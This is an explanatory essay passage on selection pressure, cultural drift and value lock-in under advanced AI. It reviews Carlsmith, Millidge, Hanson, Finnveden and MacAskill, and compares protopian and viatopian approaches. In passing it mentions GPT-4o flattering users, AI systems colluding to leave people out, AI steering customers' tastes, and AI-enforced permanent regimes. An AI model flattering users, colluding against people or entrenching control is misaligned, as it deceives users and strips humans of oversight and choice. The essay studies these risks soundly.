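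Even then, competition could cause two different problems. One is a race that all the rivals would rather avoid, like the earlier example of two companies handing control to AI. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that rivals can escape such races, because better technology may make agreements easier to enforce. He is more worried about the second problem, which is that some rivals may have values that give them a lasting advantage.

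Christiano argued in 2019 that such advantages might be rare, because people with good values can copy whatever strategy works (the *strategy-stealing assumption*). Suppose one AI system's goal is to fill the universe with happy lives and another's is to fill it with paperclips. Both first need energy, materials and security, so they can behave identically until they use what they have gathered. If they start with equal resources, neither has an advantage.

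Carlsmith's main counterexample is "locust-like" values, which favour expanding and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy lets a civilisation travel to the next one 1% faster. Locusts would do this, but someone who wanted the galaxy for happy lives, or even for paperclips, wouldn't. If both set out from the same place, the locusts would reach every later galaxy first. An agreement to slow down wouldn't help, because the locusts want to burn the galaxies.

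He lists other advantages that bad values might have. Their holders may be willing to lie and steal when others are not. They may have no frail humans to protect, or may not care whether their successors share their values. They may also act sooner because they don't stop to consider whether they will regret it.

These arguments are about hypothetical rivals, and Carlsmith admits that he can choose the rival that makes the problem hardest. Real competitors might have scruples or dependants of their own. But a mild version of the pressure doesn't require such extreme rivals. For example, a charity that raises money to fight a disease may come to treat its own growth as the goal, and charities that do so may outgrow the rest.

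Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to enforce the ban could become a tyranny or stop all further learning. He also doubts that a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless, since locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight one another, and consciousness may come with intelligence. So even if competition has a predictable outcome, it is unclear how bad that outcome would be.

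### Competition can also reward cooperation

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether fierce competition destroys everything except the drive to grow. Plankton compete for the same light and nutrients, yet no single species has taken over the oceans. One reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's advantage depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, other species gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it.

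The same mechanism could stop the growth-seekers in the 1% example. Suppose others resist them more as they spread, which lowers their growth by 0.04% for every percentage point of their share. Their advantage then disappears when they reach about 25% of the population, and the mix stays there.

The coexistence of many plankton species is only limited reassurance about values. Selection still favours whatever reproduces best within each species, so many ways of life can coexist without any of them including kindness or music.

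Millidge has a stronger argument about human values. The fierce competition that shaped our ancestors produced affection, curiosity and anger at cheats. These traits helped people work together, and a group that works together usually beats the same number of individuals acting alone. He thinks AI systems could develop similar values for the same reason.

He expects this only under certain conditions. No AI system can be too powerful for the others to restrain together. The systems must gain from trade, communicate well, remember how others behaved and have ways to punish cheating. It must also be too hard for them to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them. People follow simple rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft, and an AI system that could might have little reason to follow the rule.

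AI systems could find it easier to cooperate than people do, because they might remember each other's conduct for centuries and inspect each other's reasoning for signs of deceit. But if nobody could cheat, they would have less need for values such as honour and loyalty. They might also merge with former rivals instead of learning to live alongside them.

The most serious gap in this argument is that AI systems could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Humans are highly cooperative, yet they keep billions of hens in cages because hens can't offer a better deal or retaliate. Millidge suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in an AI society. Without something like this, AI systems might develop values that people would recognise but still give people no share in the benefits.

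### When selection is too weak

The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers quickly enough for the bends ahead. Cultures stay suited to their circumstances if there are many different ones, if war, hunger or disease eliminates those that do badly, and if neither the cultures nor their circumstances change too fast. Hanson calls the failure of this process *cultural drift*.

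He thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. Circumstances changed slowly, with the world's population doubling roughly every thousand years. Since then, nation states have absorbed most peasant cultures, and elites everywhere have adopted similar norms. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Cultures rarely die out now, because of peace and prosperity, and activists keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

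Hanson applies this to shared norms that are hard for one person to change, such as when people are expected to marry or how long they stay in education. He doesn't apply it to technology or business methods, because a single company can try a new one and others can copy it if it works.

Population genetics can show why the number of cultures matters. Suppose N equally large cultures compete, and one adopts a new custom that makes it more or less successful at spreading by a fraction s per generation. In a standard model, the chance that the custom eventually takes over everywhere is about (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). For a change of 1% in either direction, this gives:

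| Number of cultures | Chance that a helpful custom takes over | Chance that a harmful custom takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.0% | practically zero |
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 4.1% |

A helpful custom is about fifty times as likely to take over as a harmful one when there are 200 cultures, but only one and a half times as likely when there are 20. Hanson's argument therefore depends on whether today's national cultures have merged. They are more alike than they were, though Iran, Japan, Nigeria and Sweden still have very different religions and family norms. But birth rates have fallen in all four, which is why Hanson relies so much on fertility.

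He uses "drift" for two kinds of change. One is a random walk away from customs that once worked. The other is a return to human nature, as prosperous societies abandon the discipline of farming life for habits more like those of foragers, with more leisure and less religion. If people are returning to a fixed human nature, that is not drift in the sense used here, because human nature pulls them towards a particular state. Customs could then settle, even if the resulting society couldn't sustain itself.

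### Falling birth rates as evidence

Low fertility is widespread. IPS's *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) reported that more than half of all countries and areas were below the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman. Many countries that were already below it a decade ago have fallen further, according to *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026).

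The decline also seems hard to reverse. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) found that where the number of children women had over their lifetimes had fallen low, it had not recovered. Policies that encourage births can raise the number of births in a particular year, for example by leading couples to have children earlier, without much changing how many they have in total. Geruso and Spears consider persistently low fertility likely but stress that the future is uncertain.

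Hanson expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to nearly stop. Insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish in North America and Haredi Jews, would then come to dominate the world. He says these groups have been doubling every twenty years. There are about 400,000 Amish, so at that rate they would outnumber today's world population in about 290 years. Hanson compares this to the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire, but Christianity grew largely by converting adults, while the Amish attract very few converts.

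The Amish can keep growing this fast only if most of their children stay and have large families themselves. Unless outsiders join, a group whose couples each have three children must keep two-thirds of those children to avoid shrinking. If it keeps only 60%, it shrinks by 10% each generation (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). For this reason, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that inherited family size doesn't guarantee that populations will grow again.

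In the general population, children copy their parents' family size only weakly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that people have about 4% more children for each additional sibling they have. Someone from a family of five children would have only about 12% more children than someone from a family of two. The Amish pass on their way of life much more reliably, but isolation doesn't guarantee large families. Hutterite women, who live in religious farming colonies in North America, had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century and roughly half as many by the 1990s.

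*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which children reliably inherit their parents' preferences. High fertility eventually prevails, even though 80% of people initially prefer small families. Low fertility can last only if society keeps inventing new lifestyles that attract people to small families. Modern societies may well do this, since young people can copy friends, teachers and celebrities as well as parents. If so, small families spread because people readily adopt the ideas behind them, and selection is working against fertility rather than being absent.

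The record is too short to show whether high-fertility groups will eventually take over. If such a group started at 1% of the population and grew 50% more per generation than everyone else, it would make up only about 2% after two generations and would need about 11 to reach half. The lack of a rebound in fertility so far is therefore expected in either case.

Hanson's prediction about innovation is weaker still. It relies on economic models in which the number of new ideas depends on the number of people. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a review written after an interview with Hanson, points out that Charles Jones said the results of one such model "are not a forecast". It also quotes the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think specialised research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson believes Boyd is overlooking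 relevant economic research, but accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people. AI already does part of the research at the companies that develop it.

### Adaptive for whom?

*Adaptive* only means good at persisting and spreading. Farming was adaptive even though it seems to have made early farmers less healthy. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, cultural selection would be working normally. People who value liberal societies would regret this, but they wouldn't need a theory of cultural evolution to say so.

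Hanson replied in the comments that he means the loss of things people value now. He thinks the theory helps people see that other cultures could replace their own, much as Christian culture replaced pagan Roman culture. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes adaptation a means to other ends. Someone who values freedom has a reason to want a free society to survive, but no reason to make it more adaptive by giving up freedom.

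People may also disagree about which trends are harmful. *Experts* (Nater, 2026), published by a group that campaigns on population growth, cites demographers who argue that low fertility may bring economic benefits. Hanson also suspects that drift explains rising mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on education, but each has other plausible causes, and he considers fertility the clearest case.

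### Would AI restore selection?

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is somewhat more hopeful, if human-level AI or computer emulations of human brains arrive before civilisation declines. People resist letting markets decide how they marry or raise children, but they may accept letting markets decide which AI cultures survive. Those cultures could then adapt through competition. Hanson thinks people might prevent this by becoming so fond of AI that they shield it from the market, or so afraid of it that they force it to follow human culture.

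Hanson's remedy requires the strong selection that worries Bostrom and Carlsmith. If AI cultures evolved freely, those that spent resources on people might lose to those that didn't. One of Hanson's readers objected that the obvious adaptation for AI would be to cut people out altogether. The remedy might therefore preserve an adaptable civilisation but not what most people value about the present one.

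The result would also depend on what the market rewarded, and AI systems could influence that by shaping their customers' tastes. So far, people's approval has mattered more than growth for its own sake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, partly because it had been trained on their ratings. When the company removed the model from ChatGPT that August, users protested and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Users clearly affected which AI personality survived, but a company could still overrule them, and OpenAI retired the model in February 2026.

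### Settling, cycling or wandering

Growth-seeking values would take over completely only if they had a permanent advantage, nobody taxed or resisted that advantage, and growth-seekers always had room to expand. No human society has met these conditions for long. The takeover does follow mathematically from these conditions, but the claim that AI would create them rests mostly on speculation about minds that can copy themselves and about settling space.

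A cycle is possible when each type beats one rival but loses to another. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described this pattern in side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep yellow ones away. Over about six years, each colour became common in turn.

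Hanson expects a similar cycle in human history. If insular groups inherited the world, they could grow rich, merge into a new global culture and begin to drift as their predecessors did. In 1377, the historian Ibn Khaldun described a smaller version, in which tough desert tribes conquer cities, grow soft within a few generations and fall to new tribes. This makes Hanson's cycle plausible, but nobody has observed a full cycle on a global scale.

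Values can keep drifting if they make little difference to who survives, or if circumstances change before any of them becomes dominant. There is good evidence for this in trivial matters. Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley showed in 2003 that random copying can explain the distribution of popularity among American baby names. Beliefs about punishment or raising children probably affect how societies fare much more than names do, so it is risky to assume that these beliefs drift in the same way.

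Cycles and wandering can continue only while several independent groups remain. Millidge thinks AI systems might merge into ever larger minds, because they could share thoughts directly and send out copies of themselves instead of relying on subordinates who might rebel. If they formed a single mind, he doubts that anything could break it up. It would be a trap in the sense used earlier, though perhaps not a bad one, since minds with different values would probably join only if the merged mind gave those values some weight. Its values could still change from within, but no competitor would be left to replace it.

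## Could advanced AI make one arrangement permanent?

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, argues that AGI could stabilise many features of society. This depends on stopping values from changing from within. The paper explains how an institution could do this and keep pursuing almost any goals its founders chose, perhaps for trillions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues define *lock-in* as the moment when a feature of society goes from having a long-run outcome that an observer would find notably uncertain to having far fewer outcomes with a real chance. Human extinction is the simplest case. Another is many independent groups leaving Earth in different directions and never being able to coordinate again, which would rule out a single government for humanity but leave much else open. In *global value lock-in*, everyone with power ends up holding values from a much smaller set than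 before and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

The philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as the point where key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it is hard to say whether an AI system designed to dislike certain changes is able to make them. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of covering both a rash decision to freeze today's values and a society that has reflected so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

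### Storing, checking and enforcing values

A group that wanted elections to continue forever couldn't rely on a written constitution alone, because later officials would have to interpret it and couldn't ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. The group could train an AI system on its views in far more detail, including how its members would decide thousands of borderline cases, and later generations could consult it.

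Computers could store this system with almost no errors. Suppose the institution keeps nine copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage to any given digit between checks, and at each check restores the digit that most copies show. A restored digit can be wrong only if at least five copies have that digit damaged, and the chance of that is about 1 in 80 million per check. If the copies are on different continents, no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all.

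An AI system can change as it learns on the job, even if an exact copy of the original is stored. So the institution could restart the original and ask it whether the newer systems still serve the founders' aims. For an important decision, the institution could restart many copies, brief each one differently, and consult them all. It could also test its everyday systems in simulated crises and often return them to an earlier state.

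The hardest problem is that an original restarted after 10,000 years would have to learn about an unfamiliar world, and what it learned could change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution worried about this could avoid the arguments or discoveries that caused such changes. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and all other change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth because it could stagnate completely.

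Enforcement would also be easier once loyal AI systems had replaced soldiers and officials. An institution could assign a separate AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to settle space without permission.

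All of this depends on developers learning to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they choose. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it could use slow and expensive methods and ban any AI that outperformed its own. The institution would also need the support of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers. Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that such an institution is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would build it. They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure that an institution could eliminate every source of drift.

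### Why earlier regimes fell

Past regimes that tried to last had problems that AI might remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years when it lost a war. Members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer. New technologies also changed which ideas could spread, as when printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government would have no foreign enemies, and that at technological maturity no major inventions would be left to destabilize it.

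Dictators also die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) thinks the problem of succession is the key to how long a totalitarian state lasts, so he fears any technology that solves it. But Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Ending ageing would therefore do little to keep rulers in power unless they could also prevent the coups, revolts and wars that usually remove them first.

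Two estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarianism are little more than guesses. Caplan, quoted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

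### Long lives, designed successors and secure borders

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He focuses more on whether values persist than on whether a particular regime does, and describes several ways people could lock in values without a constitution.

One way for rulers to make an arrangement permanent is to stay alive. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Another way is to design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences someone chooses, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects might then sincerely support him, so he wouldn't need to watch them. Even a democracy could lose a source of moral progress if young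 people no longer grew up to disagree with their elders.

People might also modify themselves. A believer could remove his own ability to doubt, or adopt a self-preserving preference, such as wanting to obey a teacher and wanting to keep that desire. This would matter most if these people also held power for a very long time.

MacAskill adds that fewer things would disrupt anyone's plans. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid many of the mistakes that lose them power, and a single dominant country would have no rivals. Even without a dominant country, borders could freeze if defence became much easier than attack. He thinks it is plausible that defence would have this advantage in star systems, so whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely.

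A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objected that several immortal rulers with conflicting values would fight, and natural selection would start again. The best answer is secure defence, but it has never lasted. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found a way past them. For that answer to hold, defence would have to keep its advantage until technological maturity, when no new weapon could overcome it.

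MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The typical error of a forecast is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 18%. Even if he is right, most of the uncertainty about how well the future goes would remain in 2100.

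### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could become permanent even if it wasn't able to rule forever when it took power. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably hold on for 10 years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then uses the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, because the government extends its secure time in power faster than that time runs out. The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

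Doubling helps even if each stage is risky. Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage. Its chance of surviving seventeen stages, which cover more than a million years, is 0.9^17, or about 17%. If it also halves its risk at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of never falling is about 81%.

The example assumes that rulers keep getting better at staying in power. This is hard because they can't find out whether a 40-year plan works without waiting 40 years, and each longer stage exposes them to dangers that don't arise in a shorter one. AI could help by simulating those dangers, but only the ones that it or its designers could anticipate.

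### How small the risk would have to be

A million years is 10,000 centuries. An institution with a 1% chance of breaking down in each century would survive that long with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. For an even chance of lasting that long, its risk would have to be about 0.007% per century, or one in 14,000. Ord estimated the risk of a natural disaster ending civilisation at about one in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, it alone would leave the institution only a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

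An arrangement can therefore be permanent only if the risk of it ending keeps falling or if it is actively repaired. A risk that started at 1% per century and halved every century would add up to only about 2% in total.

Repair can achieve as much. Suppose five sites, far apart, each hold everything needed to run the institution, and each has a 1% chance of being destroyed per century. If nobody rebuilds them, the last site is destroyed after about 23,000 years on average. If the surviving sites rebuild each lost site before the next century begins, the institution ends only when all five are destroyed in the same century. That has a one in 10 billion chance of happening in any given century, or about one in a million over a million years.

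This calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. With even a one in 10,000 chance per century that something destroys all five at once, the chance of lasting a million years would drop back to 37%. A flaw in the original AI system is probably a bigger concern than asteroids or volcanic eruptions, because every copy would share it. Asteroids and eruptions cause global catastrophes mostly by filling the air with dust, and machines could run on nuclear energy. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure whether a single hack could cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

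### Do early choices wash out?

The opposing view is that almost everything people do now will eventually stop mattering. Tarsney (2019) models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* with *exogenous nullifying events*, which erase the difference an earlier choice made. Suppose a country gives people the right to have a human review any decision an AI system makes about them. The reform stops making a difference if a later revolution abolishes all such rights, or if a later government would have introduced the same right anyway.

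If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At 1% a year, this chance falls to one half after 69 years and to about one in 22,000 after a thousand. At one in 10,000 a year, it takes almost 7,000 years to fall to one half.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on helping people now. Thornley's *Summary* of the later version reports that, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, preventing extinction does more good if humanity settles other star systems and r, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.0135% a year (one event every 7,400 years or so, on average). If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 0.0000012% a year (one every 83 million years or so).

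Tarsney expects later events to cancel out attempts to change institutions or values at a higher rate (r) than attempts to prevent extinction. People can repeal a law, or pass it later if it fails now, but an extinct species doesn't come back. He also warns that a surviving civilisation might wander between good and bad conditions, so nobody could predict whether helping it survive would do good.

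Whether the effect of an early choice lasts also depends on the kind of change that follows. In the earlier model with a restoring pull, half of any push disappears within about seven years. Tarsney notes in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) that in a random walk, a push shifts society's expected position by the same amount at every later date. But that shift becomes tiny compared with the accumulated effect of later shocks. A push as large as a typical yearly shock raises the chance of ending up on the better side of the starting point by about 4 percentage points after a century, and by 0.04 points after a million years.

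MacAskill and Tarsney disagree less than it seems. Tarsney keeps r constant largely for simplicity, and because he wants assumptions that make the far future look hard to influence. MacAskill's mechanisms are all reasons why r might fall. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r stays at 1% a year and a 10% chance that AI reduces it to one in a million. The chance that a choice made now still matters in 100,000 years is then about 9%, almost all of it from the case where AI reduces r. Someone who thinks early choices will probably stop mattering can therefore still have a good reason to worry about lock-in.

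### Institutions that tried to last

China's first emperor declared in 221 BC that his line would rule for ten thousand generations, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later. In medieval England, wealthy people paid for priests to say mass for their souls forever. They founded more than 2,000 of these endowments, called chantries, in many towns. Being spread out protected the chantries against local misfortunes, but Parliament voted to dissolve them all in 1547.

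Some institutions have lasted much longer, usually by changing. The papacy is far more than a thousand years old, but the Catholic Church now accepts religious freedom and interest on loans, both of which it once condemned. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and this rule has survived since 1789. The Constitution also protected slavery, which ended after a civil war.

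Destroying something has often had more lasting effects than trying to preserve it. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill cites such purges as evidence that people with power often try to entrench their values.

*Position* (2026) notes that values can also outlast the institutions that produced them, although the dispute over the plough showed that some of the evidence for this is weak.

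Even the oldest institutions provide little evidence about permanence. An institution with a 3% risk of collapse per century would have a 54% chance of lasting 2,000 years but practically no chance of lasting a million. Finnveden and colleagues can fairly answer that all these institutions depended on mortal people, but this also means nobody has yet observed the kind of institution they describe.

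### What changes without an explosion

MacAskill assumes that AGI would lead to explosive technological progress. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. Several of his mechanisms would be much weaker if progress were incremental.

Concentrated power is the clearest example. A country that is one year ahead of an otherwise identical rival is 3% richer if their economies grow by 3% a year, but twice as rich if output doubles every year. Slow growth makes it harder for one country to dominate, and without a dominant power there may be nobody to begin MacAskill's sequence of 10, 20 and 40 years. Rulers would also have less reason to hurry, since they would face fewer upheavals in their lifetimes.

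Technological maturity would take longer to arrive too. Until it did, new inventions would keep changing which companies, countries and values did well. Much longer human lives would also come later, unless medicine advanced quickly for other reasons.

The ability to store an AI system exactly hardly depends on how fast AI progresses. Companies can already keep an old model and run it again unchanged, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o. An ordinary government ministry could keep the AI system it bought in 2027 and use it to check every later one. If deployment were slow and dispersed, though, thousands of organisations would keep different systems, and most could not impose theirs on anyone else.

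The argument about designed successors would apply best to gradual automation, because every organisation that replaces a worker with AI also replaces that worker's values with ones that somebody chose or trained. This requires no intelligence explosion or dominant government. Society could remain as varied as it is now if many suppliers offered different systems, but if nearly everyone bought from the same three companies, choices made at those companies could affect decisions everywhere.

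Secure defence could also arise slowly. Nuclear weapons already make it extremely dangerous to invade the countries that have them. But secure borders would settle only which country held each territory, and the people inside could still change their government and values.

An explosion could also follow a period of incremental change. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have influenced the very long run this way, if the United States leads in advanced AI and builds their liberal values into later institutions. Rules that companies and governments adopt casually during the slow period could still be in force when it becomes possible to make them permanent.

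### Entrenchment that nobody planned

Lock-in could happen without anyone wanting it. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values could stabilise by default if society reached technological maturity, people stopped ageing, and anyone could cheaply build AI that pursued any goal equally well. They add that an institution could gradually become more stable over centuries, without a single moment when its values became locked in.

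Today's AI systems could also preserve today's values by accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral attitudes that many people then considered acceptable. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) speculates that values built into government AI in 2026 could persist after people's moral views had changed. This is less likely while developers replace their models every few months, but more likely if new models learn mostly from older ones or if people's own views stop changing.

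*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the second possibility. In the model, AI systems adapt to their users' values, which can lead a population to a consensus that is worse for most or all of its groups. If users also shape the norms around them, the whole society may change more slowly. The effect is stronger when a few people have very many social connections, because values that become fixed in those people spread to everyone else. The model doesn't show how likely such a harmful consensus is.

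Many individually reasonable agreements could together have a similar effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that people and countries could use AI systems to enforce binding commitments indefinitely. If each commitment ruled out 5% of the options that earlier ones had left open, a hundred commitments would leave only 0.6% (0.95^100). Nobody would have chosen that outcome. Expiry dates would prevent it by reopening options.

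*Here Are The Pathways* notes that power could become concentrated in the same unplanned way. There is little reason to expect unplanned lock-in to preserve good values. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept that values could lock in but doubt that these would include concern for distant generations, since people favour themselves and those close to them.

Small entrenched arrangements are most dangerous when they depend on one another. Suppose a benefits office, a tax office and a court each have an independent 5% chance per year of being ready to change how their AI systems make decisions. An institution that can change alone will wait 20 years on average. If the three systems exchange so much data that all must change in the same year, the average wait is 8,000 years (1/0.05³). With five such institutions, it is 3.2 million years.

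The real wait would almost certainly be shorter, because a scandal could make all the offices ready to change at once, and AI might make it cheap to rewrite their software. A parliament could also order them to change together, as when nationalisation finally removed Britain's small coal wagons. But if its members relied on the same AI systems to draft the order and predict its effects, the parliament would have to change too.

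## Is it better to aim at a destination or to fix problems one at a time?

Systems that have grown together over decades are hard to change, so it matters how people first choose what to automate. They could decide what kind of society they want and plan towards it, or deal with the most pressing problem and leave the long run open. For example, the director of a public benefits office with 100,000 claims a year, 100 caseworkers and a six-month backlog might have to decide whether to let AI approve and refuse claims.

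### Small steps that people can undo

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for fixing problems one at a time. He contrasted the utopian engineer, who designs an ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it, with the piecemeal engineer, who changes one institution at a time to reduce a particular evil, such as unemployment or bad schools.

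Popper argued mainly that a government has to learn from its mistakes, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform. If it changes one thing at a time, the damage is usually small and reversible, and people can see what caused it, which they can't do when a hundred things change at once. Popper also expected utopian planners to silence complaints, since they can't carry out a plan that takes decades if they stop for everyone it hurts. He thought people agree more easily about which evils to remove than about what a perfect society would be like.

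The futurist Kevin Kelly later coined the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better every year without approaching a perfect state. He thinks new technologies cause almost as many problems as they solve, but that the small net benefit adds up. Something that improves by 1% a year, for example, doubles in about 70 years. *Protopianism* here means improving society by solving the most urgent problems one by one, without a final design.

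A protopian director would start with one simple type of claim, such as 2,000 applications for help with heating bills. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of them and the software wrongly refuses 4%. Forty extra people lose their payments, some of them appeal, and the office goes back to using caseworkers. If the office had automated all 100,000 of its claims at once, with the same error rates, 2,000 extra people would have lost money.

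### What this method takes for granted

Gradual automation resembles Popper's piecemeal engineering, but it may lack the most important part, which is checking the result of each step before taking the next. When thousands of organisations automate for their own reasons, each may check its own costs and error rates while nobody checks the combined effect. The result could be drift in one direction, driven by cost savings.

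Fixing problems one at a time works best when harms appear early. A claimant who is wrongly refused complains within weeks, but an office that stops hiring beginners may not run short of experienced managers for ten years. If it automated another type of claim every year, it would have automated ten more by then.

The steps also have to be reversible. If 15% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year and the office doesn't replace them, 44 of the original 100 remain after five years and 20 after ten. No single year's departures make the change irreversible, and the director can switch off the software at any time, but after ten years the remaining staff could handle only a fifth of the claims.

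Even an early and reversible harm can continue if the people it hurts have little influence. Australia's government began sending automated welfare debt notices on a large scale in 2016. Recipients complained within months, but the government kept using the method, which turned out to be unlawful, until late 2019.

### Too many problems at once

MacAskill accepts much of the case against utopias. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he notes that people in every generation have felt sure what a perfect society would be like, and that their descendants have found many of those societies appalling. But he thinks protopianism is inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Society would face several huge problems at once and have to rank them. It might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down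 to become wiser and safer first. He argues that protopianism either can't settle that choice or may favour short-term gains over long-term ones.

Popper's rule for ranking problems was to start with the most urgent evil. But the most urgent problem may not be the most important in the long run. The benefits office's backlog is urgent because people can't pay their rent, while the loss of experienced caseworkers doesn't become urgent until it is too late to prevent.

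How much this matters depends on how fast AI progresses. If one serious problem arises each year and takes a year to solve, the order hardly matters. If ten arise in the same year, the last waits nine years and may be permanent by then. MacAskill's objection is therefore strongest if AI progress is explosive. If automation takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a society that fixes problems one by one has a much better chance of keeping up, although it could still miss problems that develop slowly.

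### A waystation

MacAskill's alternative is *viatopia* ("by way of this place"), an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". He compares its position to that of a teenager who has no idea what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

MacAskill describes such a society by adapting an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also need to be able to guide its own development. It should keep many futures possible,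 encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

The *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed earlier, is one version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then spend a long period debating what kind of society would be best before committing to anything.

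One reader asked when viatopianism and protopianism would recommend different actions, since protopians also want health, wealth and safety. The benefits office may be one such case. Suppose the software works well and the director can save $1.2 million a year by dismissing the last 20 caseworkers, who cost $60,000 each. A protopian would see a budget problem and no present harm, and would probably dismiss them. A viatopian would be more inclined to keep them, buy from more than one supplier and put an expiry date on the contract, so that a later government could still choose differently.

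Keeping the staff might even pay for itself. If there were a 5% chance each year that the office would need to take back control, and having trained staff would then save $40 million, the expected saving would be $2 million a year. But nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 0.5%, and at 0.5% the staff would cost six times the expected saving. Aiming for viatopia draws attention to the risk but doesn't help measure it. A utopian director, by contrast, might decide that the ideal system is an equal income for everyone, which needs no caseworkers, and start dismantling the office.

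### Open options and firm structures

Viatopia calls for both open options and structures that people can't easily overturn, but every such structure closes some options. For example, a rule that prevents anyone from seizing power excludes every future that begins with a coup.

The best answer is to protect a few procedures, such as elections, and leave everything else open, as Finnveden and colleagues favour. This works only if people can still change the procedures when they turn out to be bad, and "hard to change" differs from "permanent" only in degree. Suppose there is a 20% chance in any decade that enough people support a change. A change that needs one such decade takes 50 years on average, while a change that needs three in a row takes about 1,550 years.

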